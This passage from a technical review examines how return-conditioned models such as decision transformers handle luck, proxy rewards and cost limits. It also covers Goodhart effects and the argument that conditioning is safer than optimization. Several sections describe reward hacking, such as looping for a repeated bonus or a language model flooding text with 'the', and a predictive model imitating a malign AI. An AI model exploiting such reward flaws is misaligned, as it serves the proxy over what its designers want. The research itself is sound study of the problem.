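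Suppose the imitator happens to pick arm 3. The expert was six times as likely to pick an arm when it was the best one, so counting this choice as evidence multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, so they have doubled overall even though the only real evidence was a failure. In one of the three runs shown, the imitator chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although only 5 of the rounds paid. Another run also settled on a wrong arm, and the third found the best one. When the researchers treated past actions as interventions, the imitator moved towards the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the imitator settles on a wrong arm, but the odds calculation explains why this happens.

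The problem disappears if the model can see what the expert knew, and it may be negligible if the observations reveal most of it. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an informed expert shows what they would have done in the same situation. This requires an expert throughout training. They considered getting the same result from recordings alone an open problem. A larger dataset wouldn't solve it, because even recordings of every possible sequence of events would omit the hidden facts behind the expert's choices.

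## Experiments in games and driving, and methods that remove luck

Most of the examples of luck so far are small enough to check by hand. In 2022, two groups tested trained decision transformers on harder tasks that depend heavily on chance, and both groups proposed fixes.

### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

Paster and colleagues built three tasks, each with a fixed set of recorded play. The first is their three-action gamble, recorded over 100,000 steps of random choices.

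The second is Connect Four, in which players take turns dropping tiles into columns and the first to line up four wins. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it misses its best move 20 per cent of the time when that move is in the rightmost column. The learner therefore has two ways to win. It can play perfectly to the end, because the player who moves first can always force a win, or it can stack tiles on the right, which works only if the opponent doesn't block. The million recorded steps come half the time from a near-perfect program and half the time from one that only stacks tiles on the right.

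The third task is 2048, a sliding puzzle in which equal tiles merge into a tile of twice the value and a new tile appears at random after each move. Learning the full game can take billions of steps, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 and ended the game as soon as the player made a 128 tile. The data are five million steps by a random player and a trained expert.

The experiments compared a decision transformer conditioned on return, the same model conditioned on ESPER's labels, and the value-based method CQL. For each of the two conditioned models, the figures below give the average return at the best of the targets tried. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

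| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figures are average scores, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so each figure is the share of wins minus the share of losses. If there are no draws, an average of r means a win rate of (1 + r) / 2. Paster and colleagues also describe the return-conditioned model as reaching about 0.2, or a win rate of 60 per cent, which agrees with the 0.24 in the table. By the same conversion, CQL won about 80 per cent of its games and ESPER more than 99 per cent. In 2048, a failed game counts as 0, so those averages are already win rates.

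A rough calculation shows how luck gets into the Connect Four data. If the near-perfect program won all its games and the stacking program won one in five, one winning game in six would be lucky. A faithful imitator of the winners would then stack in a sixth of its games and win 87 per cent of the time overall (5/6 + 1/6 × 1/5). The trained model did much worse, possibly because the near-perfect program sometimes moved at random, and a single bad move can lose the game against such a strong opponent. Lucky wins would then make up a larger share of the wins.

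When the researchers increased the 2048 data from 5 to 100 per cent of the five million frames, the return-conditioned model performed no better, as expected from the counting argument for the gamble. ESPER's returns moved closer to its targets with the additional data.

Each average in the results comes from only three runs. The researchers tuned ESPER separately for each task but ran CQL with a software library's default settings, so ESPER's lead over CQL may partly reflect tuning. They also report that a small network does about as well as the transformer, but the table supporting this has exactly the same averages and spreads as the main table. Separate runs would almost never match exactly, so one table is probably a copy of the other.

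### How ESPER groups trajectories

ESPER has to find labels that describe what the player did without revealing how chance events turned out. It does this in three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters.
2. A second network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the recorded actions, with the cluster's average as the label in place of the trajectory's own return.

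In the first stage, two helper networks use the cluster to make predictions. One predicts the action from the state and the cluster, and the other predicts the next state from the state, the action and the cluster. Training adjusts the clusters to help the first network and hurt the second, by minimizing

loss = −β₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log P(next state | state, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two aims. This is *adversarial* training, because the second network keeps trying to improve its predictions while the clusters change to spoil them.

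If a cluster contained only winning gambles, the second network could predict every win, which would raise the loss. Adding the losing gambles to that cluster lowers the loss. Putting all the trajectories into one cluster would hide the luck just as well, but the cluster would not help predict actions. In the gambling task, using one cluster per action hides the luck and still helps predict actions. Each action is then labeled with its average return, which removes the error.

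In a deterministic environment, the state and action already determine the next state, so the clusters can't help the second network. The best solution gives each trajectory its own cluster, which reduces ESPER to ordinary return conditioning. On the nine Gym datasets, which involve little randomness, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the decision transformer averaged 62.7.

A run took about an hour on one graphics processor. However, ESPER may fail if the second network can't learn to predict the environment reasonably well, and adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Different runs may find different clusters, which makes final performance vary more.

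Yang and colleagues point out two further gaps. First, the loss checks only whether a cluster reveals the next state, so if a gamble gives a random reward but always leads to the same state, ESPER can still put wins and losses in different clusters. Second, two very different clusters can have the same average return. They then get the same label, and the model mixes their behaviour, as with the drivers who swerve left and right round the obstacle.

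### Driving behind a car that may brake

In driving, luck is often what another driver does. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues studied this kind of luck in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulated car that follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the car ahead brakes hard at the last moment and stops just before the 70-metre mark; otherwise it speeds away. The model can't tell in advance which will happen. The following car earns a point per metre, at up to ten metres a second, and loses 100 points for a crash. The data are about 100,000 steps by controllers that range from cautious to reckless.

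| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, best controller's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Separate models, planning for the worst case | 78.5 | 100% |
| Separate models, planning for the best case | 46.6 | 69% |
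| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the decision transformer crashed every time the car ahead braked. Drivers in the data could get the highest returns only when the road ahead cleared, so a model that imitates those runs drives as if the road will always clear. A fast run on a clear road earns nearly 100 points, and a run that crashes near the 70-metre mark earns about −35. An even mix of the two would average a little over 30, close to the measured 28.5.

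A lower target prevented the crashes, but finding the best one meant trying twelve values in the simulator. The best target was 0.86 times the highest return, a value Villaflor and colleagues call "quite arbitrary". On a real road, testing a target that is too high could cause an accident.

Their own method trains a policy model to predict the driver's actions and a world model to predict the next states, rewards and returns. Each model also takes a few on-off switches as input, and during training the switch settings come to represent different patterns in the data. For the policy model, one setting might mean following closely and another keeping a distance. For the world model, one might mean that the car ahead brakes and another that it speeds away.

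At every step, the planner runs the two models together for each combination of settings and predicts a return for each pairing. With three policy switches and two world switches, as in this test, there are 8 × 4 = 32 pairings. For each way of driving, the planner finds the lowest of the predicted returns, and it then chooses the way of driving whose lowest return is highest:

best choice = max over ways of driving of (min over futures of the predicted return)

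The planner carries out the first action of that plan and repeats the calculation at the next step. When the researchers replaced the minimum with a maximum, the planner crashed in about 31 per cent of runs using the same two models. Separating the models therefore helped only because the planner then treated the other car's behaviour as something it couldn't choose.

Planning for the worst case can lower the average return. Suppose one action gives a return of 6 or 4 with equal probability, and another gives 100 with probability 0.99 and 3 otherwise. If the world model includes all these outcomes, the planner chooses the first action and gives up about 94 points on average. Such caution may suit driving, but it would lose too much return in many other tasks.

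The results were less clear in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The methods were trained on data from one town and tested in another with dense traffic. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, completed the most routes, at 99.0 per cent. The separate models completed 96.3 per cent, plain imitation 95.3, and the decision transformer 92.0 with the highest target and 96.0 with a tuned one. On a harder set of routes with lane changes, the tuned decision transformer had the highest driving score, 70.4, against 68.5 for the separate models. With the highest target it scored only 63.4, though it had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than the separate models. Results varied widely between runs, so the straight-road test is still the clearest evidence of crashes caused by optimism.

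Yang and colleagues argue that the policy model's switches may themselves carry information about luck. In training, the switches' settings depend on a whole stretch of driving, including what the other cars did. A setting could therefore come to mean "drive fast because the road will clear", even though the policy can't make the road clear.

### Limiting what the label can reveal

Dichotomy of Control, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, addresses this with an explicit rule about the label. It replaces the return with a learned description of the trajectory, z, and trains a model to predict actions from z by log loss. At every step, z must satisfy two constraints:

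MI(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The constraints allow z to describe the player's future actions in full, but once the history and the present action are known, z must not help to predict the reward or the next state. Covering rewards as well as states closes the first gap in ESPER. In practice, another network uses z to distinguish the real reward and next state from random ones, and training penalizes z when it helps that network.

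Nobody knows in advance which z to ask for, so the method also learns which values of z are plausible from the starting state and what average return follows each one. To act, the program samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest predicted return, V(z). Yang's group proves that the conditioned policy's average return then equals V(z), so the overconfidence is zero. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the networks make no errors and that the data match the environment's true probabilities.

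In their example, the player chooses between a sure return of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100. z can record which action the player took but not whether the gamble succeeded. The predicted returns are 10 for the sure action and 1 for the gamble, so the program picks the sure action.

The researchers tested Dichotomy of Control on the problem with a good action that the behaviour policy rarely takes. They used 1,000 samples and varied how often the good action appeared, from 10 to 50 per cent of the time. Return conditioning chose the two actions equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average at every frequency. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, they used 100 recorded attempts by a trained player that sometimes moved at random. When 30 per cent of its moves were random, Dichotomy of Control and the decision transformer performed similarly.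 At 70 per cent, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still played reasonably well. It also did better on simulated robots with added random disturbances.

Each of these results is an average of five runs. The experiments don't include ESPER, so they can't show whether it works better than Dichotomy of Control. Dichotomy of Control also needs several extra networks, and Yang's group says it still doesn't solve trajectory stitching.

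### Adding a critic

Another way to average over luck is to use a network, called a *critic*, to estimate Q-values directly. A lucky win raises a Q-value only in proportion to how often such wins happen.

According to Yang and Zhang, earlier work used critics in two ways. Some methods, such as the critic-guided decision transformer (CGDT), used a critic trained beforehand to correct return labels or offset biases in the data. Later ones, including QT and QCS, put the critic's estimate into the policy's own loss. QT minimizes

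(π(s, R) − a)² − η Q(s, π(s, R))

where π(s, R) is the model's action for state s and target R, a is the recorded action and η sets the critic's influence. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second favours actions with high Q-values whatever the target is, so a request for a mediocre return may still produce the best behaviour the model can manage.

Q-ALIGN DT (Yang and Zhang, ICML 2026) uses the critic to keep the model responsive to the target. It requires that a higher target never lead to an action with a lower Q-value. During training, the program adds a random amount to the return labels and compares the Q-values of the actions predicted before and after the change. If the label and the Q-value moved in opposite directions, the loss includes a penalty equal to the difference between the Q-values. This penalty ties the target to the ranking of actions, but the model still relies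 on the imitation loss to make the actual return match the requested one.

The critic trains alongside the policy. It estimates what will happen after an action if the policy then acts with its target raised by a fixed offset. With no offset, the critic mostly evaluates the recorded behaviour. A larger offset makes it evaluate behaviour aimed at higher returns, which brings the method closer to ordinary Q-learning.

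Yang and Zhang report these averages over nine Gym datasets. The gap is the root-mean-square difference between requested and actual scores over a wide range of targets.

| Method | Average score | Gap from target |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| CGDT | 82.4 | not reported |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS get much higher scores than the decision transformer but follow the target less well. Q-ALIGN DT does best on both measures. Part of its accuracy comes from an extra layer that processes the inputs. Removing this layer raised the gap from about 9.1 to 12.8 and left the scores almost unchanged. The method's drawbacks are that it needs critics, a second prediction for each altered label, and settings for the offset and the penalty. On a set of maze tasks with rare rewards, the researchers had to prepare the critic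 by a different method, and other methods still did better in two of the four mazes.

These tests don't show how the method handles luck, because the Gym tasks are nearly deterministic. In a gambling task, the two parts of Q-ALIGN DT's loss could conflict, since the labels are still the recorded returns. In the example of the sure 10 and the long shot, the imitation loss pairs the label 10 with the sure action and the label 100 with the long shot. The critic gives these actions Q-values of 10 and 1, so the higher label is paired with the lower Q-value, which the other part of the loss penalizes. The model's action when conditioned on a return of 100 then depends on the weight of the penalty.

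### How close the repaired methods come to maximization

In a problem with a single choice, an action's Q-value is its average return. If each action is labeled with its exact average return and no two actions have the same label, requesting the highest label always selects the action with the highest Q-value. A reward maximizer limited to the actions in the data would make the same choice.

Using average returns as labels can change the result a lot. In Russo's two-armed bandit, success conditioning picks the better arm only 50.5 per cent of the time, but a model trained with exact averages as labels picks it every time when asked for the higher average. Similarly, the good action that made up only 1 per cent of the data rises to 50 per cent under return conditioning and to 100 per cent under average labels. Luck had kept the model close to the recorded behaviour because it let the worse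 option produce many of the successes.

In longer episodes, ESPER and Dichotomy of Control choose among whole patterns of recorded behaviour, so they can miss a better plan that combines parts of two patterns. A critic can find such combinations, and Yang and Zhang claim that Q-ALIGN DT becomes a full maximizer of its critic's Q-values as the target grows without limit. Their proof has three steps:

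1. If the target is higher than every return in the data, there are no recorded actions to imitate at that target, so the imitation loss drops out.
2. What remains is a penalty for each recorded action that has a higher Q-value than the model's choice.
3. The penalty is zero only if no recorded action has a higher Q-value, so the model chooses the best one.

The theorem assumes that every possible action appears in the data for every state, which can't be true of a robot with a continuous range of movements. Without that assumption, the third step shows only that the model's chosen action has a Q-value at least as high as that of the best recorded action. An action missing from the data would also meet this condition if the critic overestimated its value, and CQL was designed to prevent this error.

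The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the recorded actions at ordinary targets while keeping their Q-values in the right order. Yang and Zhang argue that the model can do both if the dataset is consistent, but luck can make the dataset inconsistent, as in the example of the long shot.

A third difficulty is that the second step compares the very high target with all the labels in the data, whereas the actual program trains by comparing each label with a randomly shifted copy of itself. Targets far beyond those shifts have almost no effect on training, so the network's behaviour on them again depends on how it generalizes.

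Even if the theorem applied exactly, maximizing a fixed critic's Q-values would maximize reward only if those values were right. According to a second theorem, the critic approaches the best Q-values achievable with the recorded actions if its updates are exact and the offset lifts the targets above every return in the data. In practice, Yang and Zhang keep the offset moderate because large offsets can make training unstable. On the one dataset where they varied it, larger offsets generally brought higher scores, which is the direction the theorem predicts.

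The equivalence is therefore best read as describing an ideal version of the method. Unlike the original decision transformer, Q-ALIGN DT optimizes against a learned estimate, and so does Dichotomy of Control when it picks the z with the highest predicted return. If the predictions contain errors, the highest one tends to be an overestimate.

Removing luck also does not correct a proxy reward. For the apprentice whose recorded reward measures only water, the flood has the highest average return as well as the highest single return, so methods that remove luck would select it too.

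## When the recorded reward is not what was wanted

Even when the environment is deterministic and the data are ample enough for the model to deliver whatever return the user requests, the return itself can be the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a program that learned to play a racing game and achieved a high score without completing the course. The score was a *proxy reward*, a recorded reward that differs from what the designers wanted. That program had pursued the score directly. A return-conditioned model copies recorded play, so it would normally learn such a trick only if somebody in the data had already used it, perhaps by accident.

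### One exploit in ten thousand

Suppose a large record of races has scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the score normally matches the quality of the driving. One flaw in the scoring lets a driver collect the same bonus repeatedly by going in circles. In one race in 10,000, the driver exploits this flaw and scores 200, the highest score in the record.

The table shows what a model with exact probabilities would do when the user asks for different fractions of the best races. It gives the average true value of the driving when the exploit is worthless and when it does 10,000 points of damage.

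| Request | Share of races with the exploit | Average true value, worthless exploit | Average true value, damaging exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.01% | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Top 5% | 0.2% | 97.3 | 77.3 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 90.0 | −910 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0 | −10,000 |

A request for the top 5 per cent makes the exploit 20 times as frequent, the most the 1/q bound allows, but it still occurs in only one race in 500. A request for the top 0.01 per cent produces it in every race.

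A more ambitious request improves the driving up to a point. The best fraction to ask for is about 1.4 per cent if the exploit is worthless and about 14 per cent if it does damage. In the second case, the average true value is 85.8. To choose well, the user has to know how common the exploit is and how much harm it does, but a user who knew this could instead delete the races that use it from the data.

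An exact target behaves differently from a percentile. Asking for a score of exactly 100 would never produce the exploit of driving in circles, and asking for exactly 200 always would. Researchers have often set the target at or near the highest return in the data, which in this record would produce the exploit.

Edge instantiation therefore reappears, but in a weaker form than Yudkowsky describes. His apprentice searches for new ways to raise its score, whereas an exact return-conditioned model can reach only the extremes in the record. Capping the score also helps more here than it did with the cauldron. If engineers record every score above 95 as 95, the exploit ties with the best 5 per cent of honest races, and a request for 95 produces the exploit only 0.2 per cent of the time. The conditioned model samples from the races that reached 95, while a maximizer would keep looking for ways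 to make that score more certain.

A real network might not learn the exploit from one race in 10,000, since ignoring that race adds very little to the average log loss. But that protection is accidental, and better training could remove it.

### True value plus error

Most errors in a reward are less dramatic than an exploit. In general,

recorded return = true value + error

and what matters is how the average true value changes as the user asks for more. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, gave an early answer. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value, they write, everything depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls off. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed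 errors one shouldn't optimize too hard, and with light-tailed errors one can go "full speed ahead".

Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for conditioning on a recorded return of at least t. They assume that the true value and the error are independent and that the true value has a finite average. As t grows, the average true value falls back to where it was without any conditioning if two further conditions hold:

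- The error is *subexponential*. For two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that one of them does.
- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) approaches zero.

The condition on the sum means that a huge total almost always comes from one huge error, rather than from two fairly large ones.

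Suppose a trajectory's true value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so it averages 5, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. To reach a recorded return of 100, a trajectory worth 0 needs an error of at least 100, which has probability 1/10,000. A trajectory worth 10 needs an error of at least 90, which has probability 1/8,100. These probabilities are so close that trajectories worth 10 make up just 55 per cent of those that reach 100. The table compares this error with an exponential error that averages 10 and a normal (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 5.

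| Requested return, at least | Average true value, heavy-tailed error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.00 | 7.31 | 9.99 |
| 40 | 6.40 | 7.31 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 5.52 | 7.31 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.05 | 7.31 | 10.00 |

With the heavy-tailed error, requesting a modest return improves the true value, but requesting an extreme one improves it almost not at all. Requests for an exact return follow the same pattern in this example. The true value averages 5.78 when the requested return is 100 and 5.08 when it is 1,000.

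The general proof divides the possible true values into four ranges. In the middle range, true values are ordinary, so the error must make up nearly all of t. A slightly higher true value hardly changes the chance of such an error, so the true values keep the distribution they had before. The other three ranges contribute almost nothing. Very low true values are rare and need an even larger error. A fairly large true value combined with a fairly large error is much less likely than one huge error. A true value close to t is very unlikely because true values have a lighter tail than errors.

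Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) approaches zero as t grows and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the user asks for a higher recorded reward. A trajectory worth less than some amount c needs an error at least one point larger than a trajectory worth more than c + 1 needs to reach a recorded reward of t. When t is large, that extra point makes the error far less likely, so nearly all the trajectories that reach t are worth more than c, however large c is.

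If the true value and the error are both normal with an average of zero and equal spread, then on average half of any recorded return is real. A trajectory with a recorded return of 4 is worth an average of 2, and one with a recorded return of 40 is worth an average of 20. The recorded return still overstates what the user gets, but asking for a higher return does get the user more. The exponential error falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. Each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor at every level, so the gain in true value neither grows nor disappears as the recorded return rises.

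Kwa and colleagues also simulated drawing N random samples and keeping the one with the highest recorded value, which is roughly like asking for the top 1/N. With normal errors, the true value kept rising up to the largest N they tried, 65,536. With lognormal or Student's t errors, which have heavy tails, the true value rose at first and then began to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000 (the top 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent) in five of six cases. With Lévy errors, which have even heavier tails, selection never raised the true value much above zero.

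### Why a KL penalty may not help

The exponential rule for choosing targets is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty, and that penalty also fails when the base policy's returns have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case a policy can have an arbitrarily high average recorded return while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average return substantially with little KL divergence by making an enormous return slightly more likely. If returns exceed x with probability 1/x², a return above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 points to the average return, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002. The policy behaves normally in the other 9,999 of every 10,000 episodes, so its true value hardly changes unless the extreme episodes are very good or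 very bad.

The returns in any finite dataset have an upper limit, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than a literal outcome. Kwa's group did produce a similar effect in a small language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward bonus for the word "the". The recorded reward passed one billion, and the text filled with "the". They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. They also examined two existing reward models, which are networks that score text, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails.

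### When the error depends on the true value

In this analysis, "catastrophic" means only that the user ends up no better off than with plain imitation. The racing exploit leaves the user worse off than plain imitation would, because the large error occurs only in worthless races. A heavy tail isn't the cause, since the error is never more than 200 points. Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice and that intuitive ways of weakening it make the light-tail result false.

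Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution. If the true value lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet nearly all very high recorded returns come from mediocre trajectories, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues write that the average true value approaches 0 as the requested return rises. By their own argument for light tails, it should approach 1, because trajectories with true values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same recorded return. At a recorded return of 10 or more, the average is about 0.57. Under either limit, requesting a higher return eventually stops improving the true value.

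Engineers therefore can't assume a high target is safe just because errors are light-tailed. They also need to know what the trajectories with large errors are like, and they can't learn this from the recorded returns.

### The argument that conditioning is safer

Defenders of conditioning mostly have moderate requests in mind. Marks compares two ways of getting a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. Training a model on captioned pictures and asking for one captioned "cat" produces a normal-looking cat. He suggests that optimizing the world for a stated goal would produce something like that jumble, while conditioning a model of human behaviour would produce something normal that also scores well. He describes his arguments as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and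 attempts to justify an intuition.

One advantage he lists is that the model learns from recordings, so it can't break anything by experimenting during training. Methods that learn Q-values from fixed data share this advantage.

Another argument is that human data reflect values that nobody wrote into the reward. Marks extends his point about vases to flaws in a reward, which people may also decline to exploit. This argument is good when the exploit never occurs in the data, but much weaker when a few demonstrators did use it, because the good conduct of the other 9,999 drivers then has no effect on what the model does when conditioned on the top score.

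Marks also expects these models to behave in novel ways less often, which should make reward hacking and deception less likely. But he concedes that undesirable behaviour may not be very different from desirable behaviour. In the racing record, a policy that uses the exploit in 1 per cent of races does so 100 times as often as plain imitation, yet its KL divergence from plain imitation is only about 0.036.

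A model may also do something new when it faces a situation or target its data don't cover. Marks replies that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and GPT-3 tried to continue nonsense in a normal way. He takes this as weak evidence that such models will at least be predictable and safe in novel situations. It is weak partly because a normal-looking action can be harmful in the wrong situation, such as keeping up speed when the car ahead has braked. The collapse of some return-conditioned networks at high targets is more direct evidence, and it suggests the opposite.

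Even a model that imitates people well may do so in an unexpected way. Marks imagines one that plans three steps ahead using a humanlike picture of the world. A small change might make it plan four steps ahead, and its behaviour could shift in a direction that is hard to predict, though he doubts the result would look very strange. He also says that generative modelling leaves many concerns about a model's internal goals, such as deceptive alignment, unaddressed.

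### Matching the request to the quality of the reward

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes that a system optimize less hard when its goal is less reliable. The system would use a quantilizer and set q from a mathematical bound on the error in its value estimate.

This could work because the quantilizer's 1/q limit also applies to the average overestimate. In the racing record, the exploit overstates the value of a race by 200 points and occurs once in 10,000 races, so the average overestimate is 0.02 points. The quantilizer's average overestimate can be at most 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 points with q = 0.05, but it can reach 200 with q = 0.0001. If engineers halved the average overestimate in the record by improving the reward, they could also halve q and keep the same limit.

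A reply in the comments on Gillen's post concedes that the method still slightly favours policies whose value is overestimated, but argues that this bias should stay constant as the value estimate improves and the system optimizes harder.

A reliable bound is hard to get. If engineers carefully checked 1,000 races chosen at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. Finding none would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that exploits occur in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of races. At q = 0.05, exploits could still occur in up to about 6 per cent of the model's races. Rare and very harmful errors are the hardest to detect by sampling, and they are also the ones that matter most when the user asks for an extreme return.

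### What a very good outcome implies

A high return is also evidence about who or what produced the trajectory. Suppose 1 per cent of recorded drivers ram other cars, and they reach a certain high score in half their races, while everyone else reaches it in 1 per cent of theirs. Rammers then drove about a third of the races with that score. A model conditioned on the score will therefore ram other cars in about a third of its races, even if ramming earns no points and these drivers score well for some other reason.

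*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this kind of inference in models that predict text and other observations. When such a model is conditioned on an observation, its predictions reflect the states of the world most likely to have led to that observation. For example, a model conditioned on someone discovering buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would predict that the treasure is probably already there today.

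Their main worry is that a model might predict the output of other AI systems, including malign ones, without its users realizing. Requesting an implausibly good outcome makes this more likely. Suppose a malign AI wrote one in a million of the research reports in a model's training data. If one in a hundred human reports meets the requested standard and every report by the AI does, only about one in 10,000 of the reports that meet the standard comes from the AI. Now suppose the user requests a breakthrough that appears in one in a billion human reports and one in a hundred of the AI's. The AI then accounts for about 91 per cent of the reports with such a breakthrough, so a model that predicts accurately would usually imitate the AI.

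These numbers are invented. The worry applies mainly to models with broad knowledge of the world, because a model trained on one game can imitate only that game's players. But the calculation shows why a stronger request can change the type of behaviour as well as its quality.

Hubinger and colleagues also point out that users can condition only on what a model observes, not on the underlying facts. In an example they take from earlier work, a camera shows a diamond in a vault. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. A recorded return has the same limitation, since a high score can come from good driving or from going in circles.

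"Conditioning Predictive Models" suggests choosing conditions carefully so that the model predicts people rather than malign AIs. Despite the risks, it describes conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. It is more hopeful than Marks about the goals a model forms internally, arguing that prediction is simple enough to be the easiest objective for a model to adopt faithfully.

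### Asking for high return at low cost

If designers know which behaviour they want to avoid, they can record it separately as a *cost* and give the model one target for reward and another for cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. Some tasks rewarded the robots for running fast, with a cost for leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit. Others rewarded them for running in a large circle, with a cost for leaving a smaller safe area.

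The simplest version is a decision transformer with the remaining cost as an extra label. The table gives averages over five tasks. Reward is scaled so that 100 is the best return in the data, and a cost above 1 means the robot exceeded its limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer with a cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 |
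| Constrained decision transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Constrained version without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Constrained version without random actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |

The decision transformer with a cost label exceeded the cost limit in all five tasks. In one of the car tasks, it earned slightly more reward than the best recorded trajectory but incurred nearly 12 times the permitted cost. Excluding that task, its average cost was about 2.6.

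A high return and a low cost may conflict, and log loss does not train the model to put the cost first. If the best safe trajectory in the data has a return of 70, no trajectory in the data matches a request for 90 within the same cost limit. The model may keep to the limit and miss the requested return, or reach the return and exceed the limit. When Liu and colleagues fixed the cost target and raised the return target, the actual return rose and then levelled off. Without their remedy, the actual cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

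They fix this by relabeling some of the data. In this example, the program would copy the safe trajectory with a return of 70 and label the copy with a return of 90 and the permitted cost. The model then learns to respond to an impossible request by doing as well as it can within the limit. The program also filters out trajectories that were both safe and high-scoring by luck, since these outliers could spoil the training.

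The full method also predicts a bell curve of actions and draws one at random. Liu's group expects this to produce fewer actions unlike those in the data. Without this feature the average cost was 4.55, mostly because of the same car task, where the cost was 17.5, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 in the other four tasks. All these figures come from three training runs per task.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem in terms of joint coverage, meaning how often the data contain the requested return and the requested cost together. Even if a tenth of trajectories have the return and a tenth have the cost, trajectories with both may be extremely rare, because the fast robots are mostly the ones breaking the rules. The paper extends Brandfonbrener's bound to joint coverage. The published inequality for cost limits only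 how far the actual cost can fall below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above the target. The same reasoning should also give that limit.

In experiments on 34 tasks, including simulated driving, the constrained decision transformer exceeded the cost limit in 11. A new method by Bai and colleagues exceeded it in 5 and earned a higher average reward in all three groups of tasks. The new method gives more weight to trajectories with high return and low cost, uses a critic to favour actions with high Q-values, and penalizes actions with a high predicted cost. Much of the improvement may therefore come from optimizing these learned estimates.

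Human or machine demonstrations protect against exploits only if somebody has kept the exploits out of the data. Plain imitation of all the data did badly, with average costs between 2.1 and 3.4 times the limit in the three groups, because the recorded robots often broke the limits and their imitators did too. Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary decision transformers, with no cost label, on data from which they had removed the high-reward trajectories that broke the limits. These models were much safer than those trained on all the data.

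### Tests closer to reward hacking

In these experiments, the designers knew what to record as a cost. A flaw that nobody has noticed has no cost label, so the results give little evidence of how often return-conditioned models would exploit such a flaw.

Marks proposed experiments that would address this more directly. One uses a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also get a high reward by putting a bucket on its head. People would demonstrate the task by actually watering the tomatoes, and researchers would check whether the trained agent also waters them and how its behaviour changes if it later learns from its own attempts. Another experiment would test whether an agent discovers a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points.

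He also suggested repeating a study of text summaries in which a model optimized a fixed reward model trained on human ratings and ended up writing summaries that people disliked. He wanted to know whether a percentile target would lead to the same result more slowly. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* announces software for training language models with a numerical reward as an input, partly so that researchers can repeat that study by conditioning alone. The post reports no results.

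## Agents that learn from their own attempts

The models in the racing example learned from a fixed record. Many other return-conditioned agents add their own attempts to the data and train again. The returns requested in one round therefore change the behaviour that the next round starts from.

### Acting, storing and retraining

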